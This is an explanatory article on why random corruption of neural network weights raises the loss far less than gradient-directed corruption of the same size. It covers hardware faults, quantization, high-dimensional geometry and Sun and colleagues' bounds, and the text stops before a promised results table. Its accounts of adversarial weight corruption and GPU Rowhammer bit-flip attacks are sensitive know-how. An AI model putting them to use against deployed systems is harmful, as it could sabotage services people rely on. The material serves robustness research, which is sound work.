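# Why random parameter corruption changes a neural network's loss far less than gradient-based corruption of the same size

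## What it means to corrupt a network's parameters

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output through a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions. The adjustable numbers in that chain are its parameters, or weights, which are set during training and normally stay fixed afterwards. Parameter corruption means any later change to them, accidental or deliberate. The harm depends on the size of the change and, to a surprising degree, on its direction. Moving a trained network's parameters a small distance in a random direction usually leaves it working about as well as before, but moving them the same distance in the direction that increases its errors fastest can make it useless.

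The usual measure of a network's error is the loss, L(w), where w is the list of all the parameters. The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, averaged over a set of examples. For a network that sorts images into categories, a common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct category, which is close to zero when the network is confident and right but large when it is confident and wrong. Training adjusts w to make the loss small. Adding a corruption a to the parameters changes the loss by L(w + a) − L(w). Accuracy, the share of examples the network gets right, is a coarser measure because the loss can rise without any answer changing from right to wrong.

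### How stored parameters come to change

Computer memory sometimes flips a bit between 0 and 1. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies transient flips. Radiation, voltage noise and aging components can cause these without physically damaging the device. The paper gives typical error rates of 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ per bit for error-corrected data-center memory, 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸ for memory on the processor chip itself, and 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ for systems exposed to radiation. A language model with eight billion parameters at 16 bits each occupies 128 billion bits. At a rate of 10⁻¹², about one copy of the model in eight would contain a flipped bit, and at 10⁻⁸ every copy would contain more than a thousand.

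Engineers also change parameters on purpose when they quantize a network, which means storing each parameter in fewer bits to save memory and computation. Each parameter can then take only a small number of values. *Align, Then Correct* (2026), a paper on extreme quantization of language models, treats the resulting error as a perturbation added to the weights, so the error is a corruption in the sense used here.

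Errors in analog chips are closer to random noise. These chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell and use the physics of the circuit to multiply. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) models the imprecise programming of those cells as zero-mean Gaussian noise on each weight, with a size that depends on the weight and on the largest weight in its column. The stored values then drift. *VeRA+* (2026) adopts a statistical model for one type of cell in which both the average drift and its spread grow with the logarithm of elapsed time.

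Networks can also respond differently to this kind of noise. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran language models on a cluster of 16 analog chips. They compared autoregressive models, which commit to one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with diffusion models, which refine a whole masked sequence over several rounds. The diffusion models tolerated weight noise 1.4 to 3 times larger.

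Finally, an attacker may tamper with the memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that flipping bits in a graphics processor's memory can cut a model's accuracy by up to 80%. Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that attacks of this type have not been seen outside research so far.

These causes differ in what determines the direction of the corruption. Analog programming noise has a random direction. The direction of quantization error depends on the weights and the number format, and it depends on the loss only if the engineer designs the quantization method that way. An attacker can deliberately choose a direction that increases the loss.

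### Slope and curvature

The gradient g of the loss at w is a list of k slopes, one for each of the k parameters that may change. Its i-th entry, ∂L/∂wᵢ, is the rate at which the loss changes as parameter i increases and the others stay fixed. The gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, and its length G, the gradient norm, is the slope in that direction.

The Hessian H is a k-by-k matrix of second derivatives, with entries Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ. It describes curvature, meaning how the gradient changes as the parameters move. After a small step a, the gradient changes by approximately Ha (lecture notes, MIT OpenCourseWare).

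A vector v of length one is an eigenvector of the Hessian H if Hv = λv for some number λ. This number is the eigenvalue, and it equals the curvature of the loss along v. The loss curves upward in that direction if λ is positive, curves downward if λ is negative, and has no second-order curvature if λ is zero. The trace, tr(H), is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, which always equals the sum of its eigenvalues. It therefore gives the total curvature but not how that curvature is distributed across directions. In practice, the distribution is very uneven. Grosse's course notes on neural network training, *Taylor Approximations*, describe the typical pattern during training as some large positive eigenvalues, some small ones of either sign, and many zeros.

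Gradient and Hessian together give an approximation to the loss change, the second-order Taylor expansion:

L(w + a) − L(w) = aᵀg + ½aᵀHa + smaller terms.

Here aᵀg is the inner product of a and g, the sum of each parameter's change times its slope. The second term, ½aᵀHa, accounts for the slopes changing during the step. The gradient moves from g to roughly g + Ha, so its average is about g + ½Ha, and the inner product of that average with a gives both terms. The remainder shrinks faster than the square of the corruption's length.

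The expansion is local, and *VisionMX* (2026), which applies it to quantized vision models, warns that it can be invalid when errors are large or cross the sharp corners in some networks' nonlinear functions. *Align, Then Correct* notes that many quantization methods keep only the curvature term because they assume that a pretrained model has converged and its gradient is close to zero. *VisionMX* cautions that pretraining alone does not ensure an exactly zero gradient.

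### A loss with two parameters

A small invented example makes the terms easier to see. Let the loss be L(w₁, w₂) = 5w₁² + 0.05w₂², and suppose that training stopped slightly short of the minimum, at w = (0.1, 1), where the loss is 0.1. The gradient there is (1, 0.1). The Hessian has 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 10 and 0.1 and its trace is 10.1. The first parameter is the steep direction and the second the flat one. Four corruptions, all of length 0.1, have these effects:

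| Corruption a | Slope term aᵀg | Curvature term ½aᵀHa | Loss change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | +0.1000 | +0.0500 | +0.1500 |
| (−0.1, 0) | −0.1000 | +0.0500 | −0.0500 |
| (0, 0.1) | +0.0100 | +0.0005 | +0.0105 |
| (0, −0.1) | −0.0100 | +0.0005 | −0.0095 |

The slope and curvature terms add up to the exact change in loss because this loss is quadratic. A step up the steep direction raises the loss about fourteen times as much as an equally long step up the flat one. Reversing a corruption reverses the sign of the slope term but doesn't change the curvature term, which is why two of the four corruptions lower the loss.

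The length of a corruption also affects the two terms differently. Shortening the step in the steep direction from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the slope term tenfold, to 0.01, and the curvature term a hundredfold, to 0.0005. For small enough corruptions, the slope term therefore accounts for most of the change in loss, provided that the gradient is not zero.

### Why the corruption needs a size limit

Without a limit on size, a corruption can trivially ruin a network. The corruption a = −w sets every parameter to zero, so an ordinary network gives the same output for every input. This corruption affects every network equally, so it can't be used to measure how vulnerable a particular network is. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) limit the size of the corruption in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks* to "eliminate trivial corruption".

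Unless another limit is named, the limit here is on the Euclidean (L2) length of a, written ‖a‖₂, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Corruptions with ‖a‖₂ = ε form a sphere of radius ε around the trained parameters, and those with ‖a‖₂ ≤ ε form a ball. To first order, the worst case is the same for both, because any shorter corruption that raises the loss would raise it further if scaled up to length ε.

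A corruption with a large L2 length may change each parameter very little, because the length combines the changes to all the parameters. Changing a single parameter by 1 gives a corruption of length 1, and so does changing each of a million parameters by 0.001. Independent noise with standard deviation σ on each of k parameters has a length of about σ√k, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 on each of a billion parameters has a length of about 32.

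### Two ways to pick a direction

Once the radius is fixed, only the direction remains to be chosen. Sun and colleagues compare two procedures, shown here for the L2 sphere with every parameter open to change:

| | Random corruption | Gradient-based corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Find a vector | Draw k independent values from a standard normal distribution; call the result r | Compute the gradient g of the loss at w |
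| Rescale it to length ε | a = εr/‖r‖₂ | a = εg/‖g‖₂ |
| Apply it | Replace w with w + a and measure the loss | Replace w with w + a and measure the loss |
| Information needed | The number of parameters | The loss function and the data |

A vector of independent standard normal values, as in the left column, is equally likely to point in any direction, so after rescaling it is uniformly distributed over the sphere. Drawing each entry evenly from an interval such as −1 to 1 and then rescaling would favor directions toward the corners of a cube. The random procedure also takes very little computation, whereas computing the gradient over a whole dataset can take a lot, as Sun and colleagues point out.

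The right column follows from the formula aᵀg = εG cos θ, where θ is the angle between the corruption and the gradient. This inner product is largest, at εG, when θ is zero. The alignment, η, is the absolute value of cos θ. It ranges from 0 for a corruption at right angles to the gradient to 1 for one that lies along it in either direction. Gradient-based corruption has η = 1 by construction, while the η of a random corruption depends on which direction is drawn.

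Gradient-based corruption maximizes the first-order estimate of the loss increase, but it may not be the worst corruption of its size, because curvature also affects the loss. The difference is tiny in the two-parameter example, where the gradient-based corruption of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.1500 and the worst corruption of that length raises it by about 0.1503.

Random trials would also work well in that example. In a plane, a random direction has a one in four chance of falling within 45 degrees of the gradient, so ten draws have a 94% chance of including at least one that does. A steep direction therefore cannot by itself explain why random corruption is so mild in real networks, and the natural candidate is the number of dimensions.

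### Where the comparison comes from

Sun and colleagues, a group at Peking University and Huawei Noah's Ark Lab, posted their paper in June 2020 and published it at the AI conference AAAI 2021. Many studies of robustness had examined adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to mislead a network. They argued that the output depends on the parameters as much as on the input, yet the vulnerability of the parameters had received little attention.

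They proposed to measure it by the worst-case loss change, which is the largest increase in loss that any corruption of the allowed size can cause. A low value would mean that the loss does not rise steeply in any direction near the trained network's parameters. Nobody can search a sphere in millions of dimensions exhaustively, so the worst-case change has to be estimated. The paper introduced the two procedures as alternative ways to estimate it, one by sampling random points on the sphere and the other by following the gradient.

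When Sun and colleagues call random corruption ineffective, they mean that it is ineffective at finding the worst case. They also applied gradient-based corruption to individual parts of a network to find the fragile ones, and built a training method that penalizes parameters around which the loss rises steeply.

They argue that random trials are a weak test, because even many of them are unlikely to come near the worst corruption of the same length. One counterargument is that much hardware noise is undirected, so the typical loss change measures ordinary robustness. A follow-up, *Adversarial Parameter Defense by Multi-Step Risk Minimization* (2021), does define an average loss change as well as the maximum. A more basic objection is that a fixed length is the wrong constraint for either procedure, because the damage from a real fault can depend on which bit it hits. Huang, Di and Li (2026)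 found this in *Not All Errors Are Equal* for language models stored in a common 16-bit format.

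## The case that random corruption is a weak test

A random corruption is equally likely to point in any direction, so most of its effect on the loss can be calculated from the number of parameters k, the gradient norm G and the trace of the Hessian, tr(H). The running example uses k = 1,000,000, G = 1, tr(H) = 1,000 and a corruption of length ε = 0.1. A typical parameter then moves by about 0.0001, and the average curvature over all directions is 0.001.

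### The average loss change

Let a₁, …, aₖ be the entries of a random corruption a, and let E denote the average over all possible draws. The opposite corruption, −a, is just as likely as a, so each entry averages to zero. Flipping the sign of a single entry also produces an equally likely corruption. For two different parameters i and j, the product aᵢaⱼ is therefore positive as often as it is negative, by the same amounts, and it averages to zero too. The squares behave differently. They add up to ε² in every draw, and since no parameter has a special position, each square averages ε²/k. In matrix form,

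E[a] = 0 and E[aaᵀ] = (ε²/k)I,

where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

These two averages go into the second-order expansion of the loss. The slope term, aᵀg, is a weighted sum of the entries of a, so it averages to zero whatever the gradient is. The curvature term, ½aᵀHa, is half the sum of all the products Hᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ. Only the diagonal products survive the averaging, which leaves

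E[L(w + a) − L(w)] ≈ ½(H₁₁ + … + Hₖₖ)(ε²/k) = ε²tr(H)/(2k).

The mean loss change is half the squared length of the corruption times the average eigenvalue of the Hessian. The Hessian's off-diagonal entries, which describe how parameters interact, do not affect this mean.

The Hessian of the earlier two-parameter loss has trace 10.1, so for corruptions of length 0.1 the formula gives an average loss change of 0.01 × 10.1/4 = 0.02525. This is exactly the average of the four loss changes in that example (0.1500, −0.0500, 0.0105 and −0.0095).

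This calculation is the first half of Theorem 1 in the paper by Sun and colleagues, who compare the mean with the first-order worst case, εG. The mean is proportional to ε² and the worst case to ε, so the ratio of the mean to the worst case goes to zero as the corruption gets smaller. In the million-parameter example, the mean is 0.01 × 1,000/2,000,000, or 0.000005, while a corruption along the gradient raises the loss by about 0.1.

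### Why the mean is not the typical size

Those two numbers differ by a factor of 20,000, but the typical effects of random and gradient-based corruption differ by less, because much larger increases and decreases in loss can average out to nearly zero.

The mean loss change is a poor guide to whether random trials work. When the radius is reduced to 0.001 in the two-parameter example, the mean change is about 0.0000025, some 400 times smaller than the first-order gain along the gradient. Random trials still work well, because a typical draw changes the loss by about 70% of the gradient-based amount. The mean becomes negligible for small corruptions in any number of dimensions, so a small mean can't explain why random trials fail in large networks.

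The spread of the slope term does depend on the dimension in the right way. Since the slope term has mean zero, its variance is the average of its square:

Var(aᵀg) = gᵀE[aaᵀ]g = (ε²/k)gᵀg = ε²G²/k.

The first-order loss change from random corruption has a standard deviation of εG/√k. In the example this is 0.1/1,000 = 0.0001, which is 20 times the mean loss change and a thousandth of the loss increase along the gradient. A comparison between a typical random draw and the gradient should therefore use the factor √k, here 1,000, which stays the same as the corruption shrinks.

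When the loss change has a mean of 0.000005 and a spread of 0.0001, as in the example, about 52% of random corruptions raise the loss and 48% lower it. The average of a hundred draws would have a standard error of 0.00001, twice the true mean, so someone who ran that experiment could easily report that random corruption improves the network.

The balance shifts as the corruption grows, because the mean grows with ε² and the spread of the slope term with ε. Setting εG/√k equal to ε²tr(H)/(2k) gives the crossover radius (for a positive trace):

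ε = 2G√k/tr(H).

The crossover radius is 2 in the example, twenty times the radius in use. At that radius, the mean and the spread of the loss change are both 0.002, and about 84% of draws raise the loss. Well beyond it, nearly every draw raises the loss. At a radius of 20, the mean would be 0.2 and the spread of the slope term only 0.02 if the second-order expansion still held. The crossover radius falls as the gradient gets smaller, and when the gradient is exactly zero, the curvature term dominates at every radius.

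### How much the curvature term varies

The argument would be incomplete if the curvature term varied widely. Let a = εu, where u has length one. Calculating the term's variance requires the average fourth power of an entry of u and the average product of the squares of two different entries. In the lecture notes *Isoperimetry and Convex Geometry in High Dimensions*, Klartag (2026) computes the average of the sum of the fourth powers as 3/(k + 2), so each fourth power averages 3/(k(k + 2)). Because the squares of the entries add up to one, squaring their sum and taking averages shows that the product of the squares of two different entries averages 1/(k(k + 2)).

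Rotating the coordinates so that the axes lie along the eigenvectors of the Hessian turns uᵀHu into a weighted sum of squares, λ₁u₁² + … + λₖuₖ². The average of its square is then (2tr(H²) + tr(H)²)/(k(k + 2)), where tr(H²) is the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Subtracting the square of the mean, tr(H)²/k², and restoring the factor ε²/2 gives

Var(½aᵀHa) = ε⁴(tr(H²) − tr(H)²/k)/(2k(k + 2)).

The same formula, apart from the scaling, is a theorem in *Variance Reduction for Matrix Computations with Applications to Gaussian Processes* (2021). *Lifting Architectural Constraints of Injective Flows* (2023) gives a version that is easier to interpret and credits it to a 1989 paper by Girard. In this version, the variance of uᵀHu is 2/(k + 2) times the variance of the eigenvalues. The curvature term therefore varies with direction only if the eigenvalues differ, and in real networks they differ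 greatly.

The trace doesn't determine tr(H²), so the example needs an assumption about how its curvature is distributed. If 100 directions have curvature 10 and the rest have none, tr(H²) is 10,000 and the curvature term has a standard deviation of about 0.0000007, or 14% of its mean. In a more extreme case, where a single direction has the entire curvature of 1,000, the standard deviation rises to 0.000007, which is larger than the mean but still about 14 times smaller than the standard deviation of the slope term. Both cases assume that no eigenvalue is negative. Large positive and negative eigenvalues can cancel in the trace but not in tr(H²), so the standard deviation can be large even when the mean is close to zero.

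The slope and curvature terms are uncorrelated because reversing a corruption flips the sign of the slope term but doesn't change the curvature term. Their variances therefore add, and in the example the slope term accounts for almost all of the total.

| Quantity | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss change | ε²tr(H)/(2k) | 0.000005 |
| Spread of the slope term | εG/√k | 0.0001 |
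| Spread of the curvature term (100 directions of curvature 10) | square root of the variance above | 0.0000007 |
| First-order gain along the gradient | εG | 0.1 |

Numerical analysts use the same arithmetic to estimate the trace of a matrix that is too large to write down. They multiply the matrix by random vectors and average the resulting quadratic forms, a method known as the Girard–Hutchinson estimator. The survey *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026) recommends it for crude estimates, accurate to a few digits, and finds that vectors from a sphere give a lower variance than Gaussian ones. A tester can apply the same method to a network by measuring the loss at both w + a and w − a. The slope terms cancel, so the average of the two loss changes is the curvature term alone. With 100 directions of curvature 10, a couple of pairs would estimate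 the mean loss change to within about 10%, while unpaired draws would need about 40,000 measurements for the same precision. Random draws are good for measuring the average over directions but poor for finding the maximum.

### Why random directions miss the gradient

The standard deviation describes typical draws, but a search for vulnerabilities depends on rare ones. The whole distribution of the alignment η determines how likely those draws are.

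Rotate the coordinates so that the gradient lies along the first axis, and let x be the signed cosine, from −1 to 1. Corruptions with the same x form a slice of the sphere, just as points on the Earth with the same latitude form a circle. By Pythagoras' theorem the slice has radius ε√(1 − x²). It is itself a sphere whose surface has k − 2 dimensions, so its size is proportional to (1 − x²)^((k−2)/2). One correction remains. The sphere's surface tilts relative to the axis, which makes a strip covering a small range of x wider by a factor of 1/√(1 − x²). Multiplying the two factors gives the density of x, which is proportional to

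(1 − x²)^((k−3)/2).

The density of the alignment η has the same shape on the interval from 0 to 1 but is twice as high. Sun and colleagues derive this in the second half of their Theorem 1 by integrating over the angles of the sphere. They use η to estimate the loss change relative to the worst case, which is valid while the slope term dominates.

The formula gives very different distributions in low and high dimensions. In a plane, the exponent is −½ and the density is highest at the two ends, so the cosine is more likely to be near 1 or −1 than near zero. On a sphere in three dimensions, the exponent is zero and every value of the cosine is equally likely, which Klartag traces to Archimedes. From four dimensions on, the density peaks at zero. With a million parameters, the exponent is close to half a million. The density is then 61% of its peak at a cosine of 0.001, about 1% at 0.003,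 and smaller than the peak by a factor of roughly 10²² at 0.01.

Almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's area is close to its equator, which here means the corruptions at right angles to the gradient. On a globe, a circle of latitude at a height of one tenth of the radius is only half a percent shorter than the equator. In a million dimensions, the slice at that height is half a percent narrower in each of nearly a million dimensions, and those reductions multiply to a factor of about e^(−5025). Klartag puts the typical distance from the equator of a unit sphere in k dimensions at around 1/√k. The same reasoning applies to any other direction fixed in advance, so a random corruption is almost at right angles to each such direction.

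The same conclusion follows from squared length. Every corruption has a total squared length of ε², spread over a million perpendicular directions, so each direction accounts for one millionth of the total on average. With an alignment of 0.1, the gradient direction alone would account for 1% of the total, ten thousand times the average.

For small cosines, the density is very close to a normal curve with standard deviation 1/√k. Klartag, following a literature search by Diaconis and Freedman, notes that Borel made this observation in a 1914 book, in connection with the kinetic theory of gases. In the example, half of all draws have an alignment below 0.0007, and 95% have one below 0.002, meaning they are within about 0.11 degrees of perpendicular to the gradient.

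The normal approximation becomes unreliable far from the equator, but a simple bound covers the rest. A spherical cap is the part of the sphere where the signed cosine with some fixed direction is at least t. Ball, in his 1997 lectures *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry*, gives the bound

P(signed cosine ≥ t) ≤ exp(−kt²/2).

For t up to about 0.7, his proof starts by joining every point of the cap to the center of a sphere of radius one. This forms a solid cone with a rounded end, which occupies the same share of the unit ball as the cap does of the sphere. A smaller ball of radius √(1 − t²), centered on the cone's axis at distance t from the origin, contains the whole cone. The volume of a ball in k dimensions is proportional to the k-th power of its radius, so the cone occupies at most (1 − t²)^(k/2) of the unit ball, which is never more than exp(−kt²/2).

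### How many trials a random search would need

Suppose a tester draws N random corruptions and keeps the one that raises the loss most. To first order this is the draw with the largest signed cosine. The chance that at least one of N draws lands in a cap is at most N times the chance for a single draw:

P(best signed cosine ≥ t) ≤ N·exp(−kt²/2).

The right-hand side equals one when t = √(2 ln N/k), and it falls off quickly once t is larger. The best of N trials therefore reaches an alignment of only about √(2 ln N/k). With a million parameters, the numbers are these:

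| Trials N | Best alignment, about | First-order loss increase | Share of the gain along the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0030 | 0.00030 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.0043 | 0.00043 | 0.43% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0053 | 0.00053 | 0.53% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0064 | 0.00064 | 0.64% |
| 10⁸⁰ | 0.0192 | 0.00192 | 1.92% |

The last row uses a common estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. The best alignment grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of trials, N, so doubling the best alignment requires raising N to the fourth power.

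These figures slightly overstate how well random search does, because they come from an upper bound on its chance of success. For a million trials, the typical best alignment is closer to 0.0049 than 0.0053. A lower bound shows that the estimate can't be far off. *Spherical Discrepancy Minimization and Algorithmic Lower Bounds for Covering the Sphere* (2019) approximates the size of caps near the equator by the tail of a normal distribution, and bounds that tail from below by a constant times exp(−kt²/2)/(t√k). The exponential factor is the same as in Ball's bound. The extra factor of t√k in the denominator is about 5 for the best of a million trials, so it has little effect compared with the exponential.

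The same formula gives the number of trials needed to reach a given target. Suppose the target is a first-order loss increase of 0.01, a tenth of the gain along the gradient. This requires a signed cosine of at least 0.1, and a single draw achieves that with probability at most exp(−1,000,000 × 0.01/2) = e^(−5000). The search would therefore need on the order of e^5000 trials or more, a number with 2,172 digits. Using the tail of the exact density instead of Ball's bound raises the requirement to about e^5031.

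A random corruption is far less likely to raise the loss by 0.01 through curvature alone than to reach a cosine of 0.1 with the gradient. If 100 directions have curvature 10, they would have to account for a fifth of the corruption's squared length to cause that increase, but on average they account for one ten-thousandth.

### What this means for finding vulnerabilities

Finding no serious damage in many random trials gives very little information about the worst case. If a tester tries 10,000 random corruptions and none does serious damage, the tester can infer with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 corruptions of that length are seriously damaging. That inference is sound, and it may be all that matters to someone worried about undirected faults. But in the example, the corruptions that achieve even a tenth of the first-order gain occupy less than e^(−5000) of the sphere.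 The tester would get the same result whether or not those corruptions existed, while an attacker who can compute the gradient could find them without sampling at random.

More computing power doesn't help much either. Going from a hundred trials to a billion takes ten million times as much computation and roughly doubles the best loss increase. Random corruption has even less effect in larger networks if G stays the same, since every figure in the table falls in proportion to 1/√k. A somewhat artificial example shows that the gap depends on how many parameters may change as well as on how the network behaves. Adding three million parameters that the network ignores raises k from one million to four million but doesn't change the gradient norm or the gain along the gradient. A random corruption of the same length then has half its former effect, because most of its length lies along parameters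 that do nothing.

The second-order expansion used so far holds only locally, but concentration on the sphere doesn't depend on it. Klartag proves that for any set covering at least half of a unit sphere, the points farther than δ from the set occupy at most C·exp(−cδ²k) of the sphere, where C and c are constants that don't depend on the dimension. For a network, the set can be the corruptions whose loss is at or below the median. If the loss differs by at most M per unit of distance between any two corruptions on the sphere, every corruption within δε of this set has a loss of at most the median plus Mδε. The same reasoning, applied to the corruptions at or above the median, gives a lower bound of the median minus Mδε. Almost all random draws therefore give a loss within a small multiple of Mε/√k of the median, however curved the loss is.

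The median draw can still be harmful under this more general result. Random draws change the loss by nearly the same amount, but if ε is large enough, they can all ruin the network. The loss change is small in the example because the radius is small and the trace is modest. In either case, a second thousand trials will give much the same results as the first thousand and will not reveal the rare bad direction, if there is one.

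Random trials can estimate how steep the loss is. Below the crossover radius, the standard deviation of the loss changes is about εG/√k, so multiplying it by √k gives an estimate of εG. In the example, the loss changes from a hundred draws would have a standard deviation near 0.0001, with a sampling error of around 7%. The tester could then infer a first-order worst case of about 0.1 without having found a corruption that comes near it. The estimate that Sun and colleagues criticize omits this rescaling and uses the loss change from the random corruption itself as the estimate of the worst case. The rescaled estimate still gives only the size of the worst case, and a tester who wants to know which parameters are fragile also needs its direction.

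### The same gap for noisy inputs

The same geometry had already explained a similar puzzle about inputs. Image classifiers tolerate a good deal of random noise in their pixels yet fail on tiny adversarial changes. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared how far each kind of change must move an image to change its label. For a linear classifier with d input dimensions, they proved that a random direction requires about √d times the length of the shortest label-changing perturbation. The same holds for a nonlinear classifier if its decision boundaries (the surfaces where one label gives way to another) are flat enough. They also showed that the factor drops to about √(d/m) when an adversary can search for the shortest perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions. If the subspace has 1% as many dimensions as the input, the adversary needs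 a perturbation only about ten times the minimum length.

Fawzi and colleagues' measurements fit the formula closely. Over 1,000 images for each of four trained classifiers, the average length the adversary needed was 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction, for subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the input dimensions. For the larger networks, with √d around 400, even the smallest of those subspaces had more than a thousand dimensions. The evidence for a single random direction is thinner. The flatness condition becomes stricter as m/d gets smaller, and the boundaries they plotted met it for subspaces with a thousandth of the dimensions, which is still far from one direction. For a single direction, they offer the proof and an example image, on which the random noise needed to change the label was plainly visible.

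The subspace result also applies to parameters, and it shows a limit of the number-of-trials argument. N random corruptions span a random N-dimensional subspace, and when N is much smaller than k, that subspace contains a direction whose alignment with the gradient is about √(N/k). The tester can find this direction from the measured losses alone, by multiplying each corruption by the loss change it caused and adding the results. This reverses the corruptions that lowered the loss, so the parts along the gradient add up while the unrelated parts largely cancel. In the example, combining 10,000 draws this way gives an alignment of about 0.1, compared with about 0.004 for the best single draw. Rescaled to length 0.1, the combined corruption achieves the tenth of the gain that would otherwise take e^5000 independent trials.

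So the astronomical number of trials applies only when each trial starts afresh and the tester keeps only the worst result. Ten thousand loss measurements are enough for a tester who uses the result of every draw, and a million and one are enough to approximate the whole gradient. The tester measures the original loss, then measures it again after a small change to each parameter in turn. Both methods need loss differences with errors well below 0.0001, measured on the same data each time. A tester who records only whether the network's accuracy fell will usually have no differences to add up.

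## What the gradient adds, and how large the measured gap is

A tester could approximate the gradient from a million and one loss measurements, but anyone with full access to the network can get all k slopes at once with backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training. Backpropagation runs forwards and then backwards through the network, and the backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as the forward one. Computing a gradient therefore takes roughly as much computation as three loss measurements on the same data.

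Sun and colleagues describe the computation needed for a full gradient as proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples. They compare this with the computation needed to draw a random vector, which slightly overstates the gradient's disadvantage, because testing a random corruption also requires measuring the loss it causes, and the computation for that grows in the same way. Ten thousand random trials take about 3,000 times as much computation as one gradient. Even so, a single pass over a very large dataset can take too much computation. For ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, Sun and colleagues computed the gradient on the 50,000 validation images instead of the full training set.

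### The steepest direction

No corruption a of length ε has a larger first-order gain than εg/G, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Since a/ε and g/G both have length one, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2aᵀg/(εG). This can't be negative, so the first-order gain aᵀg is at most εG, with equality only when a = εg/G.

An attacker may be able to change only n of the k parameters. For any fixed choice of n parameters, the largest first-order gain is, by the same inequality, ε times the length of their part of the gradient. The attacker should therefore pick the n parameters whose gradient entries are largest in absolute value. If h is the gradient with every other entry set to zero, the best corruption is εh/‖h‖₂ and its first-order gain is ε‖h‖₂.

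The n largest squared slopes make up at least n/k of the total, so changing only those n parameters gives at least √(n/k) times the gain from changing every parameter. In the million-parameter example, changing the 100 parameters with the steepest slopes gives at least 1% of the full gain, or 0.001. This is ten times the typical effect of a random corruption of the same length across all million parameters. The gain is that low only if all the slopes are equally steep, and it rises as the gradient becomes more concentrated in a few parameters.

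In their main experiments, Sun and colleagues limit the largest change to any single parameter (the L∞ norm) rather than the L2 length. Under that limit, the best first-order corruption moves every parameter by the full ε, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative. To first order, this raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. The random corruption also moves every parameter by ε but picks each sign at random. If no slope is exactly zero, both corruptions have an L2 length of ε√k, so the experiments still compare corruptions of equal length, although the gradient-based one is not the best first-order corruption of that length.

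### How close the gradient comes to the worst case

In their Theorem 2, Sun and colleagues limit how far curvature can raise the worst case above the gradient-based loss change. Let β be an upper bound on the curvature in any direction, at every point the corruption can reach. (The paper calls this bound L, the letter used here for the loss.) Suppose also that the loss is convex in that region, meaning that it never curves downward. If every parameter may change and the limit is on L2 length, then

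worst-case loss change / gradient-based loss change ≤ 1 + βε/(2G).

A convex loss never falls below its tangent, so the gradient-based corruption raises it by at least εG. For the worst corruption, the slope adds at most εG to the loss, by Cauchy–Schwarz, and curvature adds at most ½βε². Dividing the worst corruption's maximum increase by the gradient-based corruption's minimum increase gives the bound.

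In the two-parameter example, where β is 10, the bound allows the worst case to be up to 1.50 times the gradient-based loss change, but the true ratio is about 1.002. In the million-parameter example, the bound is 1.5 if 100 directions each have curvature 10, but 51 if a single direction has the whole curvature of 1,000, even though the trace is the same in both cases. A tester who wants to use the theorem therefore needs to know the top eigenvalue.

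Real networks rarely meet the convexity condition exactly, since the Hessian of a trained network usually has some negative eigenvalues. Sun and colleagues point out that they need convexity only near the trained parameters. The proof requires even less, only that the loss at the end of the gradient step not be below its tangent, so downward curvature in other directions doesn't affect it. Without any convexity, a weaker bound holds if β also limits downward curvature. The gradient-based corruption then raises the loss by at least εG − ½βε², and the ratio is at most (1 + x)/(1 − x), where x = βε/(2G) and x is below one. For x = 0.5, this limit is 3, compared with 1.5 under convexity. A separate problem is that no finite β bounds the curvature where a network's nonlinear functions have sharp corners, because the slope jumps there.

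The most important condition is that the gradient is not zero. When G is zero, the formula εg/G is undefined. The bound grows as G shrinks, and it guarantees a ratio below 2 only for corruptions shorter than 2G/β. Successful training reduces G, so the guarantee covers a smaller region around a well-trained network than around a poorly trained one.

If the limit is on each parameter's change instead of on the L2 length, the bound becomes 1 + βkε/(2G), which is far looser. The extra factor k arises because the corruption's squared length is now kε², while the proof allows for the whole gradient lying in a single parameter. In the million-parameter example with β = 10, moving every parameter by 0.0001 gives the same L2 length of 0.1, but the bound rises from 1.5 to 501. If the loss were equally steep in every parameter, the same argument would give 1.5 again. Real gradients fall between these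 extremes.

The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing for the experiments in which Sun and colleagues limit each parameter's change. Those results are still useful evidence, because the damage from any allowed corruption is a lower bound on the worst-case damage.

### Taking more than one step

The gradient at the trained parameters becomes out of date as the parameters move. *Adversarial Parameter Defense by Multi-Step Risk Minimization* deals with this by splitting the corruption into many small steps:

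1. Start with a corruption of zero.
2. Compute the gradient at the currently corrupted parameters, using one batch of examples.
3. Add a small step in the direction that raises the loss on that batch fastest.
4. If the total corruption now exceeds the limit, replace it with the nearest allowed one. For an L2 limit, this means shrinking it to length ε. For a limit on each parameter, it means cutting any larger change back to ε.
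5. Repeat with the next batch, usually until every example has had one turn.

The steps must add up to at least ε for the corruption to be able to reach the limit. One pass through the data takes about as much computation as one full gradient, so the extra damage requires almost no additional computation.

The paper tested both methods on the same four networks: ResNet-101 (an image classifier with about a hundred layers), an object detector built on it, and two translation models. The scores below, all on a scale from 0 to 100, are accuracy for the classifier, mean average precision for the detector, and BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, for the translation models.

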